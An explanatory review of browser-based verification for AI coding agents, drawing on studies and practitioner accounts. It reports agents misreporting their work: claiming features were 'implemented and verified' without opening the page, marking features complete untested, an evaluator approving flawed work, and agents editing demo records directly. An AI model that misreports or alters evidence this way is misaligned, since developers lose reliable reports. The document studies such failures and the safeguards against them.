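In that example, the test might require `wrap-reverse`, which stacks rows of items in the opposite order. The coder learns which value the browser is using and can change it. For the checkout page, the values might be `button_bottom: 844` and `bar_top: 764`, so no model has to judge from a picture whether the button is covered.

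The diagnostic model chooses what to measure but never interprets the results. An earlier version also interpreted them, and on a calculator project it reported that the wrong page had loaded, a button was missing and the server had failed critically. The calculator was nearly correct, and the coding agent spent more than 40 steps working on problems that didn't exist. The number of calculator tasks passed on the first attempt fell from 11 to 4. Similarly, in the repair test in *ScreenProof*, the fixer did worse with another model's specific findings than with none.

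*LiveWorkspace* (2026) divides the work similarly for agents that recreate a page from a screenshot. The agent reasons about the page's structure, while ordinary code measures how the current page differs from the target.

### Comparing the facts with an ordinary retry

The coding agent got a second attempt in every condition, so the trial shows what the facts added to a retry that had only the test errors:

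| Coder | Feedback for the second attempt | Passed first time | Passed within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Test errors | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Test errors and facts chosen by GLM-5 | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Test errors and facts chosen by GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5 | Test errors | 25.0% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5 | Test errors and facts chosen by GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 37.7% |

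An ordinary retry raised MiniMax's pass rate by 8.6 points, and a retry with facts chosen by GLM-5 raised it by 11.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having another attempt with the error messages.

Yang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of retried tasks that passed. They switched WatchPoint on only for the kinds of project where browser inspection seemed most useful. There, 38 of 66 retried tasks (57.6%) passed when the agent had the facts, compared with 45.1% when it had test errors alone, a difference of about eight tasks. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the two runs had different first attempts and so retried different tasks.

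Even in full-stack projects, where WatchPoint was off in both runs, the share of tasks passed within two attempts fell from 38% to 17%. One early failure can make a whole project fail. The researchers estimate that chance alone can move the overall pass rate by 6 points in either direction, far more than the overall gain of 1.5 points.

The 6.8-point drop for GLM-5, the stronger coder, is only just outside that range. That run was already 3 points behind after the first attempt, before the coder had received any facts. Still, the logs contain cases where the facts described a symptom correctly but led the coder to change code that worked. A coder that can already solve a problem from the error message has less to gain from extra observations and can still be distracted by them.

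Together, the two scripts that collected the facts took about 15 seconds per task and added less than 2% to the cost of running the coder.

### Where browser inspection didn't help

The browser is WatchPoint's distinctive feature, but its browser scripts produced usable values on only 36 of the 66 retries, compared with 59 for its terminal scripts. On projects built with interface frameworks such as React and Vue, the browser scripts worked on 1 of 15 retries. The agent still recovered 9 of those 15 tasks, so browser values can explain at most one of those recoveries.

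Every retry with usable browser values also had usable terminal values. The trial therefore can't show what the browser contributed by itself, and some of WatchPoint's gain may come from reading files and running type checks.

A measured value can also mislead if the script measures the wrong thing. In a drawing project, the scripts contacted the wrong ports and reported server and build errors unrelated to the agent's work. The coder spent its whole second attempt editing a shared configuration file and failed, which forfeited all 20 tasks. It had passed 15 in the earlier run without WatchPoint. *WatchPoint* also attributes this drop to chance differences in the first attempts, so the size of the harm is unclear. Runtime facts, like screenshots, need to be checked to confirm that they come from the right page and the current build.

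The retries also had failed assertions to show where WatchPoint should look, and these came from the same tests that graded the final work. Coding agents often lack this help. If a developer asks for a discount field and nobody has written a test for it, there is no failed assertion to investigate. The trial therefore measures how well browser facts help an agent repair a known failure, but not how well they help it discover one.

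### A loop of testing, repair and retesting

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a procedure that starts from a bug report instead of a failed test. NorthCUA is a family of models trained to operate computers, and its developers use the procedure partly to collect training material:

1. **Issue.** A user's report describes something wrong in a web application.
2. **Expected behaviour.** The system turns the report into a list of browser actions and expected results, which stays fixed from then on.
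3. **Browser test.** A coding agent edits the code and starts the application. A separate web agent then carries out the listed actions.
4. **Report.** The web agent returns its verdict with the actions and screenshots behind it.
5. **Repair and retest.** The coding agent uses the report to revise the code, and the web agent tests the new version against the same expectation.

In an illustrative example, a user changes a record's title from "Delivery plan" to "Delivery plan v2" and saves it. The new title appears on the page, but the old one returns after a reload, which is almost the same fault as the checkout page had. The test list includes a reload, so the web agent finds the fault and the coding agent learns exactly when the title reverts.

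Reloading a page can reveal that a change was lost, but a change can also be saved with the wrong value. In one case from *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user asked an agent to set a wetland sensor to medium priority. The interface showed a normal-priority update, while independent checks of the stored record found low priority. The visual judgement was still a pass. An agent can avoid this mistake by comparing the stored value with the request as well as with what the page showed before the reload.

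NorthCUA's developers also describe a repair to a car maker's homepage. In the first test, the web agent clicked "Learn more" and found that the confirmation message disappeared after a wait. When the agent narrowed the page to 320 pixels, the navigation links covered the logo. The coding agent added a lasting message below the button and hid the text links on narrow screens, leaving the menu button. In the retest, the message stayed and nothing covered the logo.

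The first test checked five items, but the retest checked only three of them. The retest is good evidence that the two reported faults were gone, but weaker evidence that the repair broke nothing else, because the two items it skipped might have passed before the edit and failed after it. For the same reason, an agent that repairs the checkout page's payment bar should rerun the whole script, including the desktop version that already worked.

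A browser test can fail because the test itself is wrong, and a coding agent that doesn't check for this may change a working page to suit it. *InterWebCoder* (2026), which generates web pages together with their tests, first determines which of the two to repair. If a control disappears or becomes hidden or disabled after the earlier actions have succeeded, it attributes the failure to the page.

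The NorthCUA report doesn't compare its procedure with a coding agent that had the same number of repair attempts but no browser. Its examples show how the procedure can find faults, but not how often it leads to a better result.

### Separating feedback from extra attempts

A retry can succeed without any new information. In a small part of the WatchPoint study, two graduate students replaced the diagnostic model and wrote comments on failed pages. One wrote "I think it's fine" about a failed calculator task, and the agent's retry passed. The agent also passed a task after the same student wrote that the site couldn't be reached. It still had the test errors, which were evidently enough for it to pass.

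Of the 22 retries that followed students' comments, 12 (54.5%) succeeded, which Yang and colleagues compare with WatchPoint's 57.6%. Given those two cases, the similar rates don't show that the human comments and the automated facts were equally useful. The comparison is also unclear because it includes the calculator project, for which the researchers list WatchPoint as switched off.

*ReLook* makes a cleaner comparison by letting the same trained model revise each page up to three times, either with the critic's feedback or by rereading its own code without screenshots. Feedback raised Qwen's visual score from 25.4 to 27.9 and Llama's from 22.3 to 23.1. Because both conditions had the same revision limit, these modest gains probably come from the feedback. However, requests took much longer, averaging 123 seconds instead of 18.

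A recent experiment with a much stronger model found a similarly small effect. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), an agent built on GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing code. It passed 83.0% of the structural checks without seeing the canvas and 85.6% when it saw the drawing after each turn. Drawings don't have buttons that fail silently, so the result is weak evidence about operating an interface. But it suggests that a strong model can often predict the picture its code will produce.

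Larger gains tend to come from trials that change several things at once. In *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models recreate interactive pages from videos, with three rounds of browser testing and repair. The score of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 40.4 to 57.5 out of 100, slightly above that of a single attempt by GPT-5.5. However, the improved version also had extra training and received its feedback from a far larger model. The repair loop also replayed the same reference actions as the final test, so the agent was partly fitting its repairs to that test.

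To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need at least three groups with the same coder and budget. One would retry with no new information, another would get test errors or other text, and a third would get both that text and the browser. Each group would need several runs because results can vary by chance. In the WatchPoint study, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail on the first attempt from one run to the next, although nothing relevant had changed and the researchers had set the model to be as predictable as possible.

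The money spent on a browser session could pay for more attempts instead. VF-Coder cost as much as 14 single attempts by the same model. If attempts were independent, two would give a 39% chance that at least one was right, compared with 28% for VF-Coder. The real figure would be lower because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, and the agent would still need a way to recognise the right attempt. Liu and colleagues didn't test this alternative.

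### Better pages and accurate claims

These trials grade the finished program, not the agent's message about it. VF-Coder's planner stops when it judges that every detected fault is fixed, or when it runs out of steps. Its success rate was 28%, so 72% of the programs failed the final test. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those the planner had judged finished.

An agent can complete more tasks than another and still report its results less accurately. Suppose one agent uses a browser, completes 28 of 100 tasks and reports success on 90. Even if those 90 include all 28 successes, only 31% of its success reports are right. Another agent, without a browser, completes 22 of 100 tasks and reports success on 25. It is right about 20 of those, or 80%. A developer who has no time to check the work would do better to rely on the second agent's reports.

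A browser could make the first agent's claims more persuasive without making them more accurate, because every report would come with a screenshot. Researchers could measure the accuracy by recording what the agent claims before the final test, then counting how many of its claims of success were true.

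## Reports from working teams

Developers who use coding agents at work rarely count how many of the agents' success reports are true, but several have described false ones. Ogbemudia (2026), in *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, complains of agents that ran the type checker and the tests, then announced "Implemented and verified" though nobody had opened the page. In Tag1's *Code Is the Bridge* (2026), the software architect Marco Molinari recalls asking Claude Code for a new field and a form. The agent told him the feature worked as expected, but when he opened the page he found a white screen.

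Accounts like these show that a failure happens and what a team did about it. They seldom give a rate, because people write about the failures they remember and don't count the tasks that went well. Fair comparisons are also scarce. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) reviews 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on harnesses (the tools, memory and control loops that developers build around a model). Zaninotto singles out one comparison as about the only proper measurement in the field. In it, the same model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, and success rates ranged from 68% to 88%.

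That range is five tasks. If every harness had an independent 80% chance of solving each task and tried each one once, the best and worst would typically differ by about five tasks through luck alone.

Many of these reports come from organizations with something to sell. Anthropic sells Claude, Google's Chrome team makes the browser tools that its case study describes, and Tag1 is a consultancy. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so its descriptions of failures are fairly credible, but its claims about speed and quality need more support.

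### Features marked as finished

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, deals with projects too long for a single session. Each new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones. Anthropic found that an agent would often try to build a whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much had been built and declare the job done. A summary of the post with the same title lists a third problem, that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from end to end.

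Anthropic's remedy starts with an agent that turns the user's request into a list of features, all marked as failing. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries. The entry for the "New Chat" button has five steps:

1. Go to the main interface.
2. Click the button.
3. Verify that a new conversation exists.
4. Check that the chat area shows its welcome state.
5. Verify that the conversation appears in the sidebar.

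Later sessions work through the list and mark features as passing. According to a summary by JR Academy, a feature passes only after the agent has tested it as a user would, with a browser automation tool such as Puppeteer. Passing unit tests or making a successful request with `curl`, a command-line program that fetches what a server sends without rendering the page or running its scripts, isn't enough.

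The browser changes what an agent has to do before it can call a feature finished, but the agent can still mark a feature as passing without trying it. Anthropic's rules let the agent change only the pass marks in the list of requirements, and forbid it to edit or delete entries. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk, adds that the team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. These precautions protect the requirements better than the marks, since the agent that wrote the feature also decides whether it passed.

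Browser tools can also miss some of what a user sees. When a page calls `alert()` or `confirm()`, the browser draws the message box outside the page, so the box isn't in the DOM or in an ordinary page screenshot. An agent that tests a "Delete this order?" prompt may conclude that the delete button does nothing, or its tool may dismiss the prompt before the agent learns of it.

### A separate evaluator that uses the application

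In Anthropic's March 2026 post *Harness design for long-running application development*, Prithvi Rajasekaran assigns checking to a separate agent. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. His system has three agents: a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator that builds the application, and an evaluator that operates it through Playwright and also tests the server and database.

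In the first version, the generator worked on one feature at a time. Before any code was written, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean for that feature. These agreements were much like the fixed checklists that researchers give to judges, and the one for a level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then graded the result for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the feature failed and the generator received a description of the problems.

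Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent on one request, for a program that lets people make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's application looked about right when he opened it. He could place characters on the screen, but they didn't respond to the keyboard because the code connecting them to the game was broken. Nothing on the screen showed the cause. In the three-agent version he could play the game, although his character sank into a platform after landing on it and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

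The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run and produced a better game. But the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted, so neither difference measures what the evaluator contributed. Rajasekaran tried one request and judged the results himself, knowing which system had made which.

In early runs, Rajasekaran's evaluator found real problems, decided they weren't serious, and approved the work. Andrade and colleagues measured this same agreement bias. The evaluator also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, but it still missed small layout faults, awkward interactions, and bugs deep inside features that it hadn't explored.

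This tuning fits the evaluator to one person's judgement on a few projects, so another team would probably have to do its own. Anthropic still considers it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

An earlier experiment in the same post shows that an evaluator's scores can differ from the developer's preferences. A generator designed a web page and revised it 5 to 15 times in response to an evaluator's critique. The scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run over the last one. Full runs took up to four hours, partly because the evaluator navigated the live page instead of scoring a still image.

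### Controls that looked finished

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran simplified the system. The generator built the whole application without dividing it into features, and the evaluator ran only after the build was finished. He asked for a browser-based music production program. The run cost $124 and took about four hours. The generator used most of that time, over two hours.

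The evaluator's first report praised the design but noted that several central features were only for display. Users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the generator made repairs, a second round of testing showed that the record button switched on and off without capturing microphone audio. Users still couldn't split a clip or change its length by dragging its edge.

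The record button was there, looked right, and changed when someone pressed it, so a screenshot would not have revealed the fault. To find the fault, the evaluator had to look for the recording that pressing the button should have produced. The evaluator was also limited because Claude can't hear, which made its feedback less useful for judging the music itself.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The evaluator caught significant problems throughout a build with Opus 4.5, but with Opus 4.6 it was unnecessary for many tasks, though still useful for the hardest parts. This judgement is based on a handful of runs, and developers can't always tell in advance whether a model will do a task reliably alone. The advice will also become more dated with each new model, and several versions of Claude have come out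 since.

### A record that the agent assembles

An evaluator reduces the developer's work only if the developer trusts it. Simon Willison, an independent developer, wanted to see for himself what an agent had built without repeating all of its steps. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) presents two small command-line tools for this.

Showboat builds a document in Markdown, a plain-text format that many programs display with headings and pictures. The agent adds to it one command at a time:

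- `init` starts the document with a title and the time.
- `note` adds the agent's commentary.
- `exec` runs a command and saves both the command and its output.
- `image` runs a command that prints the location of a picture, then copies the picture into the demonstration.
- `pop` removes the latest entry if something went wrong.
- `verify` runs the recorded commands again and checks whether anything has changed.

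Rodney controls Chrome from the command line, so an agent can use it inside a Showboat document to open pages, click links, run JavaScript and save screenshots. For example, the agent might open the checkout page, press Apply, print the total and take a screenshot. The developer would then see each command followed by its output.

With `exec`, the output comes from the program rather than the agent's description of it, so the agent can't misreport a total by accident. But Willison has seen agents cheat by editing the Markdown file directly, which could leave outputs that don't match what happened. He mentions this briefly and doesn't say how often it occurred.

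The format has other gaps even when nobody edits the file. The `image` command accepts any picture, so a picture in the document isn't necessarily a screenshot of the new feature. In Willison's own example, the command downloads a logo from a website. The agent can also use `pop` to remove a failed attempt, leaving only the one that worked. That suits a demonstration, but a reader checking whether the feature fails intermittently needs to see the failures too.

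Running `verify` would expose some altered outputs. If an agent had changed the total in the document from 50.00 to 45.00, rerunning the command would print 50.00 again. But a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because some commands, such as one that prints the time, give a different output on every run. Willison says he isn't entirely convinced by the design of `verify`.

Willison writes that he never trusts a feature until he has seen it running, so he doesn't treat the document as a replacement for using the software. In another post, he describes having the agent publish one project through GitHub Pages, a free web host, so he could try it while the agent was still building. GitHub Pages serves only static files, so this suits a small game better than a shop whose discounts depend on a server.

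### A rule that agents must check first

Chrome for Developers' *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding* (2026) describes P2ER, a digital agency that had trouble with agents claiming work was finished without verifying it. P2ER added a rule to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for its agents. Before an agent says that a service is available or a component renders, it must confirm this from log output, the compiler or a browser.

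Taken literally, the rule lets an agent support a claim about appearance with a compiler message, which would be poor evidence. In practice, P2ER's agents also use Chrome DevTools for agents, a server that gives them Chrome's inspection and control tools. They sign in to a test copy of a site and click through it with live data, such as hotel prices that change with the season. The agency says the prepared data in its ordinary tests often hid faults in how parts of a site worked together. The agents also check for the text `MISSING_MESSAGE`, which appears where a translation is missing.

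An agent checks appearance by comparing a screenshot with an image of the intended design. The screenshots come from Storybook, a tool that displays each component separately from the rest of the site. This works for checking a button's colour and spacing. It would miss the payment bar on the checkout page, because Storybook would show the discount form without the bar unless someone had set up an example with both.

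P2ER's setup for running several agents at once is useful to other teams. Each task gets its own copy of the code, its own server port and its own copy of the database, and browser tests may use only that port. This makes an agent less likely to take a screenshot of another agent's version of the page, or to have its shopping basket emptied by a different test. When someone approves the task, a program deletes the database copy.

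The published benefits are harder to assess. The case study's heading claims a tenfold increase in speed, but P2ER used to close issues in one to three days on average and now closes most of them within a day, at most about a threefold improvement. Releases went from once a week to several times a day, but a team can release more often without completing more work. The case study doesn't count the faults that agents found, missed or wrongly reported before or after the change. People still review every proposed change at the end.

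### The same game with and without a browser

Molinari made a more direct comparison. He gave two Claude Code sessions the same model and prompt, which asked for a copy of Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out rows of bricks. Only one session could test its work in a real browser. Adding the browser required one extra paragraph in the agent's instruction file and one extra software package.

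The design is sound in that only one thing differed between the runs, and Molinari published the material so that others could repeat the comparison. But a single pair of runs can't show how much a browser helps. Molinari points out that the same prompt can produce good code one day and a bug the next. Separating the browser's effect from this variation would require at least several games from each set-up, graded by someone who didn't know which set-up produced which game.

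Breakout is also an unusual test of a browser because the ball keeps moving while the agent decides what to do. An agent may have trouble playing the game even if the game works. Slower pages, such as forms, would be closer to what most teams build.

Tag1's figure for the cost of setting up a browser for a small project is close to nothing, excluding the tokens the agent uses to operate the browser. A real shop would also need test accounts, sample products and a way to test payments without charging anyone.

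### Records from outside the agent

If an agent can edit its own evidence, a separate program can keep the record. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes a service that runs Chrome on Cloudflare's network for agents to control. Coding tools such as Cursor and OpenCode can connect to it. The service can record a session's clicks, page changes and navigation for a developer to replay. Developers can also watch the session live, and a person can take over when the agent gets stuck, for instance at a login page.

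A recording of this kind is better evidence of what happened than a document the agent assembles, because the agent doesn't write it. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. But Cloudflare offers it for debugging, and somebody still has to watch the session and know what the page should have done to judge whether it worked. The remote browser also has to reach the page, which is harder when the page runs only on the developer's computer.

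Anthropic's course on running several agents suggests using a subagent (a helper with its own instructions) to run the application and check its behaviour. This adds another check before the developer sees the work, but an agent still produces the record.

A tool's maker can decide what the tool records and who writes the record, while the team decides who examines it. At P2ER, agents file the result of each subtask as a GitHub issue, and people review the finished code. Willison reads the demonstration himself. In *Your coding agent should watch its own work run*, the developer specifies before the agent starts which workflows to test, such as submitting a form or searching for something that returns no results, and asks for a screenshot of each step. Choosing the workflows in advance stops the agent from demonstrating only the parts that work.

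### What another person needs to repeat a check

A reviewer who receives a screenshot and the sentence "the discount works" can't repeat the test. The record below, for the invented checkout page, would be enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code version | Commit `4f2c9e1`, with no other changes |
| Address | `localhost:4107/checkout`, from a server started on that commit |
| Browser and viewport | Playwright's Chromium at 390 × 844 with `isMobile` on, and at 1280 × 720 |
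| Test data | New browser profile, one lamp at 50.00, valid code SAVE10 |
| Steps | Add the lamp, open the checkout, enter the code, click Apply, reload |
| Assertions | Total is 50.00 at first, 45.00 after Apply and 45.00 after the reload |
| Images | The end of the page on the phone, before and after the repair |
| Not checked | The final bill, a second device, Safari on a real phone |

A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. The identifier is useful only if the agent tested exactly that version. If the agent edited a stylesheet but left the edit out of the commit, the page may work only on the agent's machine.

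The test data can also change. If SAVE10 expires next week, the same steps will fail even though the code is fine. P2ER's agents test with live hotel prices, so an assertion that a room costs 180 may be true only today. A script can avoid this by reading the price first, then checking that the discount takes 10% off. A team that deletes its test database after approval, as P2ER does, should keep the commands that created it in case someone needs to investigate later.

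Before-and-after screenshots are most useful when only the code has changed between them. To show that a payment bar no longer covers the Apply button, for example, the agent should capture the old and new versions at the same screen size and scroll position. If the first screenshot shows the desktop layout and the second shows the phone layout, the reviewer has to guess which differences come from the fix.

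The script should also run on the old version, where it ought to fail. Willison asks his agents to write a test first, watch it fail, and then write the code that makes it pass. If a script for the covered button passes before the repair, perhaps because the agent used a desktop viewport or sent the click directly to the button, it can't show that the repair did anything.

Something other than the agent should run the script again. Many teams have a build service that downloads each proposed version of the code, starts it on a clean machine and runs the tests. This exposes outputs the agent altered, files it forgot to include, tests it ran against an old server, and data that existed only on its computer. The agent shouldn't be able to change the service's settings or skip the test.

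A clean rerun shows that the result is repeatable, but it can't correct a wrong expected total, so the reviewer has to compare the test's assertions with the request. If the agent changed an existing test in the same edit, the reviewer should find out why.

### What the checks cost

Browser checks use up tokens because the model usually receives a new description of the page after each step. Galea, a blogger who uses several browser tools with Claude, prefers a program that returns compact accessibility snapshots for tasks with 20 or more interactions, since complete copies of the DOM use far more tokens. Its drawback, he says, is that it opens a clean browser, which isn't signed in to anything.

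Agents can also save tokens by letting code carry out many steps without returning to the model. P2ER's agents do this for long, repetitive procedures. They also sign in by running JavaScript inside the page, which fills in a complicated form in one step. That is reasonable for a login form that the agent only has to get past, but an agent that tests a new discount form this way bypasses the fields and buttons that a shopper has to use.

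Checks can also become expensive when teams run too many. Willison describes StrongDM, a company that forbids people to review code and relies partly on large groups of testing agents. He does not want to spend thousands of dollars on such testing, and a script with a few assertions would usually be enough for a small edit.

*Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop* argues for running checks that use fewer resources first and leaving the browser until last. A type checker, for example, can find a misspelled function name without opening a page. The post makes two exceptions. An agent may open the browser early to learn something that only a browser can show. When the task is to match a reference picture, the agent should also take screenshots throughout, using a script that captures fixed views and calculates the difference so that the agent doesn't have to navigate the page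 each time.

If an agent makes 12 edits and a browser script takes two minutes, running the script after every edit takes 24 minutes, while running it once at the end takes two. If the final run fails, the agent may not know which edit caused the fault. But if it saved a commit after each edit, it can test the middle version, rule out the half of the edits that can't contain the cause, and repeat. With 12 edits this takes at most four more runs, for a total of at most ten minutes. The method needs a script that returns the same result every time it tests the same version, which is another reason to use assertions rather than a model's opinion of a screenshot.

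Checking only at the end saves nothing if later edits depend on a faulty one. Agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment failed more often when they started from broken code. One browser check at the end is probably enough for a single button, but in a project that takes hours, it makes more sense to check each feature before building on it, unless the model rarely makes mistakes on that kind of work. Rajasekaran followed the same reasoning in switching from checking every feature to checking at the end.

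The final check, wherever it comes, has to test what the agent is going to claim. *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop* describes checking that the page loads as weak evidence. For the discount field, the last run should apply a code at both phone and desktop sizes and reload the page.

The developer's time may be the tightest limit. Molinari argues that code now takes little effort to produce but as much effort to check as it did five years ago. Anthropic's course advises starting with two or three parallel sessions and adding more only while one person can keep up with the reviews. A long recording for every edit would make keeping up harder. A reviewer can read three assertions and look at two pictures in a minute or so, and open the full recording if something doesn't match.
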